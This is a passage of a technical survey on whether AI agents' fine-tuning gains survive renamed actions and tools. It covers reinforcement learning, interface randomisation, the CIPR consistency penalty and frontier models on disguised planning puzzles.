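A direct test of the habit is to show the agent the new names while the environment still accepts the old ones. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model solved 98% of puzzles with these names and none when the prompt replaced them with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. They then built what they call a fake environment, where the prompt asks for numbers but only the original words count. The model solved 93% of puzzles there, so nearly all of the drop had come from writing the old words rather than from being unable to solve the puzzles. A Llama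 model gave almost the same result, scoring 92%, 0% and 90% under the same three conditions.

The test can also suggest that something other than habit caused the loss. In a card game, Lin and colleagues trained models to count each face card as 10, then told them to count it as 5. This changes a rule rather than a name, but the same reasoning applies. The Llama model fell from 71% to 0% but scored 68% when scoring used the old value, so it had ignored the new instruction. The Qwen model fell from 61% to 23% but scored only 1% with the old value, so its remaining errors must have had another cause.

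For WebShop, the equivalent would be a prompt that lists `query` and `select` and a wrapper that also accepts `search` and `click`. Calls that use the old names would explain the collapse if AgentLM-13B's score returned to about 60, but not if it stayed near 4.

The next step is to try a more tolerant parser, one that accepts small departures from the required format, such as a missing bracket or an extra space, as long as the intended action is unambiguous. If the gain returned, that would mean the agent had adopted the new name but failed to format it correctly. Lin and colleagues also use a validity score, the share of responses that use an allowed action, whether or not it is a good move. High validity with a low task score suggests that the agent is choosing poor moves rather than failing to produce allowed actions.

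Another easy test is to show the agent a worked example of the new names. AgentBench's WebShop prompt already includes one, a perfume purchase, which evidently isn't enough for AgentLM. In a stronger version, the tester sends a correct `query` call on the agent's behalf and lets it continue from the results page with that call in its history. If the agent then writes `select` without trouble, its difficulty is in starting to use the new names. If it returns to `click`, it has a deeper problem turning an instruction it can read into the right action.

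The old names may also remain in the agent's memory, outside the model itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents received notes from previous versions of an environment. The notes reduced the number of tool calls but did not raise success, and in several settings lowered it, apparently because agents trusted the notes over the current list of tools. A tester should therefore clear an agent's memory before attributing a lost gain to its training.

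Software around the model can have the same problem. *TabAgent* (2026) renamed the tools that a small classifier shortlists for an agent. The classifier uses statistics on how often each tool had been useful. Its precision changed by at most 0.1 points when these statistics carried over to the new names, but otherwise fell by 24 points with meaningless names and by 43 with synonyms. The drop therefore came almost entirely from losing the statistics.

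### How the loss changes during training

Each of these checks applies to one version of a model, and its result can change as training continues. In Gu and colleagues' eight-pass training runs, IR tracked how much of the gain was lost under renaming. On the database tasks, the renamed scores first fell and then recovered, while IR rose early and then fell slightly. In SciWorld, the gap between the original and renamed scores persisted and IR stayed high, and it was higher for Gemma 3 4B than for Qwen3-8B throughout training.

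Lv and colleagues report a similar dip. They saved their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B every 200 training steps and tested each version on 880 questions. The table shows its accuracy with the original names and after renaming a single tool, `get_adult_cost_by_name`, to either `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` or `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, which only inserts a "1". The accuracies with the original names are calculated from the ratios they report.

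| Training steps | Original name | Synonym | "1" inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 29.2 |
| 200 | 65.6 | 66.6 | 64.0 |
| 400 | 80.8 | 71.3 | 58.6 |
| 600 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 64.4 |
| 800 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 66.9 |

Between 200 and 400 steps, accuracy rose by 15 points with the original name and fell by 5 with the "1" inserted. By 800 steps, the agent had recovered most of its loss with the synonym but only part of it with the inserted "1". A 22-point fall from renaming one price tool is very large, since price questions make up about a third of the data. Surprisingly, the smaller change did more damage, perhaps because a name that looks almost like the old one is easier to misread as it.

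The size of the loss varied by tool. Changing `search_map_coordinates` to `lookup_location_latlong` lowered the fine-tuned agent's score by about 5 to 8 points at every stage, while renaming the distance tool to `calculate_separation_via_positions` lowered it by less than 2. Inserting a small word into either tool's name lowered the score by less than a point. An average over all tools would hide these differences, so a tester who finds a loss should try renaming the tools one at a time.

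Further training doesn't always help. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, success under changed instructions typically rose briefly and then collapsed to near zero, while success under the original instructions stayed good. Validity started high and then fell quickly, so the models lost the ability to follow the new instructions during the same training that taught them the task.

These curves matter because developers usually save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best validation score. If the validation tasks use the original names, this can favour a more brittle checkpoint. Someone choosing between Lv and colleagues' checkpoints at 200 and 400 steps would pick the one at 400, and would lose accuracy if a "1" were added to the tool's name. The rule doesn't always mislead, since the checkpoint at 800 steps was the best of the five in all three columns.

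*TaskFrame* (2026) fine-tuned a model to break down tasks in a video game and tested it on 539 multiple-choice questions from recordings outside the training set. Guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored 39.5%, below the 51.2% of the model it started from. It scored higher than the original model on the quarter of questions worded most like the training data (76.1% vs. 70.1%), but much lower on the least familiar quarter (17.0% vs. 35.6%). Validation on clips held out from the training data had missed this problem because their annotations used the same phrasing.

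A developer can guard against this by also scoring each checkpoint with renamed actions. The final test should use different names from those used to choose the checkpoint, since choosing by score favours a checkpoint that happens to handle those particular names well.

### Do many actions and little data cause shortcuts?

Gu and colleagues attribute shortcuts to having many actions to learn from little data, and SciWorld is their main example. But shortcuts don't seem to depend only on this, because the fine-tuned models made almost no legacy calls in AgentGym's weather environment, which has even less data per action. It has 311 recordings for 19 tools, or about 16 per tool, compared with about 82 per command in SciWorld. IR there was between 0.91 and 0.95 for three of the four models. The new weather names resemble the old ones, which may have made them easier to adopt, though resemblance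 can also cause trouble, as it did when Lv and colleagues inserted a "1" into names.

AgentBench doesn't fit well either. Its knowledge-base environment has seven functions and 324 recordings, and both AgentLM models had an IR of about 1 there. ALFWorld has a similar number of recordings and only two renamed labels, but produced the value of 15.5. Sokoban, which is outside these benchmarks, is another counterexample. Lin and colleagues' models learned four moves from 3,981 examples, about a thousand per move, and still failed completely when the names changed.

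Repetition may explain the pattern better. Multiplying the number of recordings by their average length gives about 42,000 rounds of training for SciWorld, 32,000 for ALFWorld, 20,000 for WebShop, and fewer than 5,000 for each of the other AgentGym environments. Gemma 3 4B's legacy calls with synonyms follow the same order, at 13.2, 5.5 and 4.0 for the first three and at most 1.1 for the rest. A model that has written `go to` tens of thousands of times might well keep writing it. However, longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make legacy calls, so some of this match would appear even if repetition had no effect.

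Both explanations rest on correlations across a few environments that also differ in difficulty, scoring and the wording of their commands. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could fine-tune one base model on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 SciWorld recordings and compare the share of the gain that survives in each case, then repeat this with tasks that need only a few of the commands. Gu and colleagues did not vary the data this way.

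Lin and colleagues propose a third cause that depends on neither quantity. Their training prompts never changed the names of the moves, so the model could learn to ignore that part of the prompt and attend only to the puzzle. If they are right, more recordings with the same names would not teach an agent to read the names.

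## Reinforcement learning and training on several interfaces

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing a task, not for reproducing a recording word for word, so its gains might depend less on action names. But the reward doesn't discourage reliance on familiar names while the interface stays fixed. In the published tests, gains from reinforcement learning survived plain renaming well but other changes much less well, including some that look just as harmless.

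### Two kinds of training from one model

Lv and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on their map and price questions, once by imitation of recorded solutions and once by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Both runs continued until accuracy with the original tools levelled off. They then changed one of the twelve tools at a time. The table averages their results over three tools, and S is the surviving share.

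| Change to one tool | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | S, imitation | S, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 | | |
| Synonym | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Small word or "1" inserted | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Random identifier | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Familiar name kept, use forbidden | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

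The reinforcement-learning agent kept its whole gain under all three kinds of renaming, while the imitation agent lost about a fifth of its gain when a random identifier replaced a tool's name. Both did worse in the semantic trap (last row of the table). The share of its gain that each agent kept overstates its robustness, because only one of the twelve tool names changed and many questions never needed that tool. These shares aren't comparable with those from PIPE, which renames every action.

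The agents differed most when a tool returned an error naming its replacement. The imitation agent's accuracy fell from 82.3% to between 48.9% and 65.1%, depending on the tool. The reinforcement-learning agent lost less than 3 points. Lv and colleagues suggest that it learned to act on errors because ignoring them in training reduced its reward. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning also used a learning rate thirty times lower, so it may have changed the model less. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

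Reinforcement learning did not stop the agent from relying on shortcuts. In the semantic trap, its surviving share fell from about 1.1 after 40 training steps to 0.77 after 280, so it seems to have relied more on names as training went on. It also learned a fixed order of calls. When Lv and colleagues swapped each tool's inputs and outputs, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 43.6%, even though the descriptions gave the new order.

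The tools ran in a simulated map database. Lv and colleagues repeated much of the experiment with a commercial map service's driving-distance tool, retraining both agents on its real responses, and found the same patterns.

### ToolRL and changes to the tool list

ToolRL is a public recipe for training models to call tools with GRPO. It rewards correct calls and correct format. Tajdini and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on 3,920 examples, then tested the model on 2,501 single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Training raised accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3%, a gain of 9.6 points. Under a set of changes absent from training, average accuracy rose from 33.9% to 40.6%, a gain of 6.7 points, so the surviving share was 0.70.

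That average combines very different changes, and plain renaming isn't one of them. The table separates them and adds the result for neutral names.

| Change | Before ToolRL | After ToolRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 73.3 | 9.6 |
| Neutral names for all tools and arguments | 61.5 | 70.7 | 9.2 |
| Typos and decoy tools | 59.9 | 71.6 | 11.7 |
| Costlier or slower equivalent, user asks for the better one | 24.2 | 29.3 | 5.1 |
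| Costlier or slower equivalent, user states no preference | 17.7 | 20.9 | 3.2 |

With tool names such as `function_01`, 96% of the gain survived. This is less surprising given that Tajdini and colleagues measured the gain on a benchmark separate from the training examples, where memorised tool names could have contributed little. An agent trained and tested in WebShop has far more opportunity to depend on action names, because every purchase uses the same two actions.

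The gain from ToolRL shrank when the tool list contained two tools for the same job. In a question about the founder of Buddhism, for example, the tool with the familiar name `religion.get_origin` costs $0.210 per call, while an otherwise identical tool called `religion.get_origin_1` costs $0.010. The benchmark counts only the cheaper tool as correct, so an agent that chooses the familiar name gets the question wrong. ToolRL did little to correct this error.

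The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The user asks the agent to describe the tools before acting but never asks for the cheaper or faster one. Choosing the costlier tool is wasteful but doesn't violate any instruction, so part of the low score reflects the agent's failure to follow a preference nobody had stated.

*AgentRobustBench* makes it possible to check this pattern on other models. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on 199 single-turn tasks, to which they applied 22 kinds of change. The models include three trained with ToolRL and the models they were trained from. Across all 21, decoy tools typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, misleading names and cost information by about 40, and a failed first call by about 30. Larger models weren't reliably better. For example, LoopTool-32B, trained for tool use, lost 51 points to misleading names and costs, while its 8B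 version lost 43.

The next table shows how many points ToolRL added under each group of changes, calculated from the published scores.

| Starting model | No change | Typos and rewording | Decoy tools | Misleading names and costs | Failed first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 5.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 2.6 | −4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 1.9 | −1.2 |

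The two models with clear gains kept them under rewording and decoys, but the gains shrank by more than half when names or costs were misleading. After a failed first call, such as a timeout, all three trained models did slightly worse than the models they started from. The individual figures are rough, since each accuracy on the unchanged tasks has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points.

Imitation did much more damage than reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to imitate about 4,000 clean examples. After a failed first call, it succeeded about 2% of the time, compared with 32% for the ToolRL version and 37% for the untrained model. Together with Lv and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that imitating flawless examples teaches a model to disregard errors. A renamed interface that rejects old names and sends back corrections tests for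 this weakness.

### Moving to a different environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents with GRPO in one text environment and tested them in four others. The five environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, TextCraft, BabyAI and SearchQA, a question-answering task with a search engine. In the training environment, scores rose by an average of 51 points for the 3B Qwen model and 41 points for the 7B model, but in the other environments they rose by only about 3 points.

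Those 3 points don't show how much of the gain depended on action names, because the tasks, observations and required knowledge changed too. Some individual results are more informative. The 7B agent trained on SearchQA improved on WebShop from 28.6 to 47.1 without any practice at shopping. In the transcripts, the untrained agent pasted the customer's whole request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. The trained agent had learned to write good queries, and that skill carried over to a different interface.

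Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which they think the agent came to depend on. That does not explain why the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The conference version of the paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes transfer to new environments as "unstable", which fits these results better than the March preprint's "weaker".

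### Rewording the request

An agent can also depend on the exact words of its instructions. To test this, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) built ALFWorld-Para, described in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. It rewords 226 household instructions in 29 ways but leaves the commands and the rooms unchanged. For example, "put a book in sidetable" might become "could you put a book in the sidetable?" when the action is reworded, or "put a novel in the end table" when the objects are replaced with synonyms.

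The table gives success rates for 7B agents trained from Qwen2.5 with four reinforcement-learning methods. PPO is an older standard method, GiGPO is the variant of GRPO that also compares single actions, and StraTA is a newer method in which the agent first sets a strategy. The larger Qwen3-14B was not trained on ALFWorld.

| Model | Original wording | All 29 rewordings | Object words unchanged | Detail added to object words | Object synonyms |
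|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 24.2 | 15.3 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| PPO | 86.0 | 49.8 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| GRPO | 75.8 | 50.9 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| GiGPO | 95.8 | 61.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| StraTA | 92.1 | 62.5 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1 | 60.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |

GiGPO's lead over Qwen3-14B shrank from 13.7 points with the original wording to 1.7 with the rewordings. PPO led GRPO by about 10 points with the original wording but fell slightly behind it with the rewordings. The original ranking was therefore not a reliable basis for choosing between these agents for users who phrase things in their own way.

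Object synonyms caused nearly all of the loss. About 93% of GiGPO's gain survived when only the action part of the instruction changed, but only 11% survived when a synonym replaced the object's name. The overall score of 61.8 therefore depends heavily on the share of rewordings that use object synonyms, which is 10 of 29 in this test.

The seven action rewordings that kept an action verb or an explicit request did little harm. Questions and hints, such as "is the book in the sidetable yet?", did more. An agent that takes this as a question has arguably understood it correctly, so failing on such a rewording is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

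The agents still knew what the synonyms meant. Given a synonym and the full list of ALFWorld's object labels, the 7B models picked the right label nearly 80% of the time, and reinforcement learning hardly changed that. They failed when they had to act. Kim and colleagues looked at the steps where an agent could see the object it needed but had not yet picked it up. The trained agents took the object in over 90% of those steps with the original labels, but in only 20% to 56% with synonyms. An agent looking for a novel can see a book and keep searching, because something labelled "novel" might still be in a drawer.

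Kim and colleagues then wrote a small program that compares the user's word with the labels seen so far and, once a better match seems unlikely, replaces the word in the instruction with the closest label. Without retraining, GiGPO's success with object synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%. The agent therefore still had most of the skill it seemed to have lost and could use it once the instruction contained the familiar word.

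The same pattern appeared in SciWorld, where four agents trained with reinforcement learning averaged 50.9 with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 with reworded actions, and 29.9 with object synonyms. A test that renames only the commands would not detect the drop seen with object synonyms.

### Hiding the names

The simplest remedy is to make action names uninformative during training. *Function masking* replaces tool and argument names with random strings, so a model can identify the right tool only from its description. As in a renamed benchmark, the new name must replace the old one everywhere, including in the call the model learns to produce.

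An agent trained with masked names may follow ordinary names again when it encounters them in deployment. Tajdini and colleagues avoid this by keeping their adapter in deployment, so the agent still sees only neutral names, which can't mislead it.

Neutral names don't help every model trained without them. They raised ToolRL's accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B from 29.3% to 46.0% in the tests where the user asks for the cheaper or faster tool. But these tests deliberately give the familiar name to the worse tool, so neutral names remove the misleading cue. On the newer Qwen3.5-4B, which mostly avoided picking the worse tool anyway, neutral names lowered ToolRL's accuracy in all three groups of changes.

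Hiding names also leaves other cues in place. If the right tool usually comes first in the training examples, a model can learn to choose the first tool, whatever its name.

### Training on many interfaces

A broader remedy is to vary several parts of the interface during training, which roboticists call *domain randomisation*. They train a robot in simulations with varied lighting, friction and weights, hoping the real world will look like one more variation.

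Zhou and colleagues applied the idea in ToolRL-DR. They kept ToolRL's code and settings but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, using 16 of their 22 kinds of change and omitting the six kinds of failed call. Qwen2.5-3B did about as well on unchanged tasks (64.3%) as after ordinary ToolRL (63.8%), and its average accuracy under all 22 changes rose from 40.4% to 46.3%.

Accuracy after a failed first call also improved, by about 9 points, although the model had never trained on such failures. One reason is that the new agent gave up less often. The share of failed attempts in which the agent wrote only text and made no new call fell from 47% to 34%. The new agent still often retried with a wrong call.

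Lv and colleagues tried a similar remedy for imitation, called Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, which alters 30% of the recordings. Some get reworded or noisy tool names. Others get an error message partway through, followed by a correct recovery, or a fatal error followed by a refusal to answer. In the semantic trap for the price tool, the ordinary imitation agent lost 50.4% of its accuracy, while the agent trained on altered recordings lost 4.1%. Altered names alone reduced the loss to 14.9%, and inserted errors alone reduced it to 30.1%.

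Training has to vary the part of the interface that the agent might otherwise memorise. Xi and colleagues trained agents on their five environments, both one after another and mixed together, and the agents did well in all five either way. But each environment had a fixed set of commands, so an agent could still learn one set of names per environment. *AgentRefine* came closer to this by generating many environments, and its agent was the one whose performance did not drop when ALFWorld's commands changed.

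All these methods train the model on each altered example separately. They reward success under every interface used in training but never compare the model's choices under two equivalent interfaces. The model can therefore learn to handle each variation in the training data while keeping a shortcut that works for all of them.

### Penalising different choices under equivalent interfaces

In *Cross-Interface Policy Regularization* (CIPR), published in October 2026, Tajdini and colleagues compare an agent's tool preferences under two interfaces. Whoever alters an interface knows which new tool corresponds to which old one, and CIPR uses this to penalise an agent that favours a tool under one interface but not its counterpart under the other.

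The method starts with the neutral names and makes an altered copy of each training example. In the copy, every tool is joined by a worse version of itself, which is described as deprecated or slower, for instance, or whose inputs lack something the task needs. A program gives all the tools new neutral names and shuffles their order. The right tool is still available, but the agent can find it only by reading the descriptions and inputs.

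At each point where the agent could call a tool, the training program reads off the probability that the model assigns to every tool and to making no call. It then compares the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) × log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here a runs over the possible actions, q(a) is the probability of an action under the neutral interface, and p(a) is the probability of the equivalent action under the altered one. Suppose an agent chooses between two tools with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the neutral interface, but 0.5 each after the order changes. Then D is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the probabilities had stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, D would be zero.

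The full objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = task loss + λ₁ × D(names changed) + λ₂ × D(names, order and twins changed)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. For the λ₁ term, the program takes a response the agent has already written, changes the tool names throughout, and recalculates the probabilities. This takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to write anything new. For the λ₂ term, the agent writes several fresh responses under each interface, and the program compares the average probabilities. Fresh responses are necessary because an agent that sees a new, slower twin ought to reason about it, and penalising any change in its reasoning would discourage that.

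The training treats q as fixed, so the choices under the altered interface move towards those under the neutral one. A twin doesn't exist under the neutral interface, so its q is close to zero and any probability the agent gives it makes the penalty large. An agent that makes the same wrong choice under both interfaces gets no penalty, so the task loss is still needed to train it to choose the right tool.

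### How much the penalty helps

The table shows what each step added for Qwen2.5-3B on BFCL. The last column averages results across the three groups of changes, none of which appeared in training.

| Training | Names shown in the test | No change | Typos and decoys | Better tool requested | No stated preference | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | original | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 40.6 |
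| ToolRL | neutral | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 | 49.5 |
| ToolRL with altered interfaces | neutral | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| CIPR | neutral | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 | 56.1 |

CIPR improved the average by 15.5 points over ordinary ToolRL. Neutral names account for 8.9 of those points, training on altered interfaces for 4.7, and the consistency penalty for 1.9. On Qwen3.5-4B, CIPR raised the average from 76.4% to 80.7%, and the penalty contributed 1.0 point of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from steps that don't need the penalty. Each result comes from a single training run, and the published error margins don't include variation between runs, so the penalty's contribution is uncertain.

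CIPR mostly removed the errors it targets. Under neutral names, when the user stated no preference, Qwen3.5-4B called the costlier or slower tool less often with CIPR than with ToolRL, by 24.6 percentage points. Argument errors barely changed because the penalty ignores arguments. The agent also failed to make any call on 388 more of the 30,012 tests. Sometimes it described the tools, as the user had asked, and then stopped to ask whether to go ahead.

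The results are weaker outside single calls. On τ²-bench, where an agent handles airline and retail requests over many turns, CIPR left Qwen3.5-4B with a smaller gap between original and altered interfaces than ordinary ToolRL did. But ToolRL scored higher under every condition. In retail, it scored 66.7 with the original interface and 63.2 to 65.5 with the altered ones, while CIPR scored 57.3 with the original and 54.7 to 58.3 with the altered ones. A company would probably prefer ToolRL's agent despite its larger gap. On RoTBench's noisy tool names, Qwen3.5-4B did better when Tajdini and colleagues trained it on altered interfaces without the penalty.

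CIPR's most striking result is the recovery of AgentLM-7B's WebShop score, which had fallen from 78.9 to 5.5 under synonyms. Tajdini and colleagues trained a copy of the agent to make the same choices under neutral names as the released version made under the original ones, and added the penalty for changed names. The copy scored 76.0 with the synonyms `find` and `press`, although it had trained only on neutral names.

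The copy recovered almost the whole score by learning from the released agent's own choices, with no new rewards or examples from a better shopper. AgentLM-7B evidently had the shopping skill already, and its score originally collapsed because training had tied that skill to an interface, much as the household agents' skill was tied to the word "book".

The retrained copy still scored zero when the two names were swapped, so Tajdini and colleagues keep the adapter in deployment.

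### Why tests need changes that training did not include

Tajdini and colleagues removed parts of CIPR and showed that an agent can pass a renaming test while still relying on a different shortcut. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-3B, using neutral names in training or testing. They then gave each version tool lists containing two equivalent tools, one cheaper or faster than the other, and the user asked for the cheaper or faster one. The table shows how accuracy depended on which of the two was listed first.

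| Training interface | No equivalent tool added | Right tool first | Costlier or slower tool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ToolRL | 70.7 | 59.7 | 32.4 |
| One near-duplicate tool added | 74.7 | 70.8 | 16.5 |
| Tools shuffled | 73.5 | 36.3 | 59.9 |
| Twins added and tools shuffled | 74.7 | 60.5 | 46.9 |

The version trained with one added tool did very well in a renaming test, solving 74.7% of the ordinary tasks under neutral names, more than ToolRL did with the original names. But when two tools did the same job, it largely chose by position. It was right 70.8% of the time if the better tool came first and 16.5% if it came second, presumably because the added tool had usually come later in its training examples. The consistency penalty didn't cause this, since a version without it scored 72.0% and 16.1%.

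Shuffling the tools in training also left the agent reliant on position, but in reverse, so it did better when the right tool came second. Only combining twins with shuffling brought the scores for the two orders within about 14 points of each other. The average scores alone would have hidden these differences, because they are similar for the version with one added tool (43.7%) and ordinary ToolRL (46.0%).

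If a tester publishes a list of replacement names, developers can add those names to their training data, deliberately or because they use the same public code. Their agents will then do well on the renamed benchmark. That result would show that the agents can handle those names, but not that they read descriptions or would cope with a reordered list.

The test therefore needs a *held-out perturbation*, a kind of change that the developer did not use in training. New words alone may not be enough, because an agent trained on hundreds of random names may handle any new name and still choose tools by position, follow a false hint about cost, or ignore an error message. Reordering the tools, adding an equivalent tool, and withdrawing a tool partway through a task are different kinds of change, and an agent can learn to handle one without the others.

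Zhou and colleagues measured how much it matters whether training includes the kind of change used in the test. Ordinary ToolRL was right in 18.8% of their tests with misleading names and costs. Training on typos, rewording and decoy tools raised this to 23.0%. Adding misleading names and costs to the training, with the training set kept the same size, raised it to 30.3%. Training without the kind of change used in the test therefore produced only about a third of the improvement. A benchmark that used the same changes for training and testing would have included all of the improvement in the agent's score.

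Testing on interface changes that were not used in training can also reveal differences between methods. CIPR and ordinary training on altered interfaces scored within about a point of each other on both Qwen models when tested with twins and shuffling, the changes used in training. They differed by 2 to 3 points only in the tests with costlier and slower tools.

Qwen2.5-3B trained with CIPR still followed familiar names, a shortcut that CIPR's usual test doesn't reveal. With the original names and no adapter, it chose the better tool in 28.7% of cases, compared with 60.5% under neutral names in the same order. Ordinary ToolRL scored 29.6% with the original names. Training under neutral names had taught the CIPR model to read descriptions only when the names were uninformative.

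Such a test requires developers to report which changes they trained on and testers to keep some of theirs private. A tester can write several kinds of change, publish examples of some, and run the final test on the rest, with the tools in at least two orders and a separate score for each. Once the tester publishes the private changes, they can enter the next agent's training data, and the tester needs new ones.

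## Frontier models under renamed actions and tools

Most of the agents that lost part of a gain under new names were small models fine-tuned on a few environments. Frontier models are much larger and are trained on far more varied material, so they may depend less on any one set of names. On planning puzzles, the best of them do almost as well when the names are random strings as when they are ordinary words. Whether the same holds for tools is less clear, because few tests of recent models rename only the tools.

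### Planning with meaningless names

Blocksworld is a classic puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. It has four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), and the planner can hold only one block at a time. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues published a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block on top of another "craves" it. The rules stay the same. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), the accuracy of ordinary chat models dropped to almost zero on this version. The first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, still reached 20% to 30%.

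Results like these supported the view that language models match familiar patterns and can't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; revised in 2026 to cover newer models) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, carrying passengers by elevator and painting floor tiles with robots. Its Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps, while the most widely used Blocksworld tests have at most five blocks.

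Each prompt formally defines every action by the conditions it requires and its effects. For example, `drive` requires the truck to be in a city connected to the destination, and afterwards the truck is at the destination. In the disguised version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with random strings. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and a separate program checked the plan.

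| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 0.94 |

The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 tasks. It uses only the formal rules, so names can't affect it. Random strings therefore did not make the tasks themselves harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat this program with ordinary names and came within three tasks of it with random ones. Gemini's loss of 14 tasks could be due to chance, since the standard error of each score is about 9 tasks. GPT-5's loss of 53 and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64 are too large to be due to chance.

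The test is harder than symbol renaming in WebShop because the objects and their properties lose their names along with the actions. It is easier in one respect, since a formal definition states exactly what an action does and a real tool's description rarely does. The models wrote each plan in one go, without error messages, so the scores measure how well a model can work with unfamiliar names, but not whether an agent would return to the old ones over a long series of calls.

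*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested partial renaming in a smaller experiment. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, attempted the same 40 Blocksworld tasks as a growing share of the names was replaced with meaningless ones. It solved 67.5% of the tasks with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all. The model never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. The differences between neighbouring steps mean little with only 40 tasks, but the overall decline suggests that a test that renames one tool out of many will understate the effect of renaming them all.

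### Treating successive models as a gain

Corrêa and colleagues tested several generations of models from the same developers, so the improvement from one generation to the next can serve as a proxy for the gain from training. The last column of the table shows a 95% range calculated by Fieller's method, treating the four scores as independent.

| From | To | Gain, ordinary names | Gain, random strings | S | Range |
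|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 185 | 152 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 89 | 1.06 | 0.69 to 1.64 |

About four fifths of OpenAI's improvement carried over to tasks with random names. Google's improvement carried over completely, although the uncertainty range includes a loss of almost a third. Comparisons between closer model versions are too noisy to be useful. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, the gain was 12 tasks with ordinary names and 28 with random ones, which gives an S of 2.33, but the 12-task gain is no larger than its standard error.

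These shares measure progress between products, so they can't replace a before-and-after test of one round of training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may differ in size, data, architecture and several kinds of training, and GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training on reasoning problems probably explains most of the jump, which is plausible, but this comparison can't confirm it.

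GPT-4.1's low starting score is also a problem. It solved only 20 of these tasks with ordinary names, so renaming could lower its score by at most 20. On easier puzzles with four blocks, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that it solved 92% with the ordinary names and 18% with the Mystery Blocksworld ones. We therefore can't tell from its zero on the harder tasks that it has some ability to use new names, or how heavily it depends on the old ones. An easier set of tasks could give a quite different S for the same two models.

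Developers may also have trained models on disguised planning problems, which have been public since 2023. If so, part of the recent improvement would come from practice at this kind of renaming and might not extend to renamed tools.

### A closer comparison with open models

Open models allow something closer to a before-and-after test, because developers often release the model they started from. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested several such models on 300 four-block puzzles, with ordinary names and with the original Mystery Blocksworld names. Alibaba's Qwen team built the reasoning model QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made two other models by training Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the shares are calculated from them.

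| Starting model | Trained model | Ordinary names, before and after | Mystery names, before and after | S |
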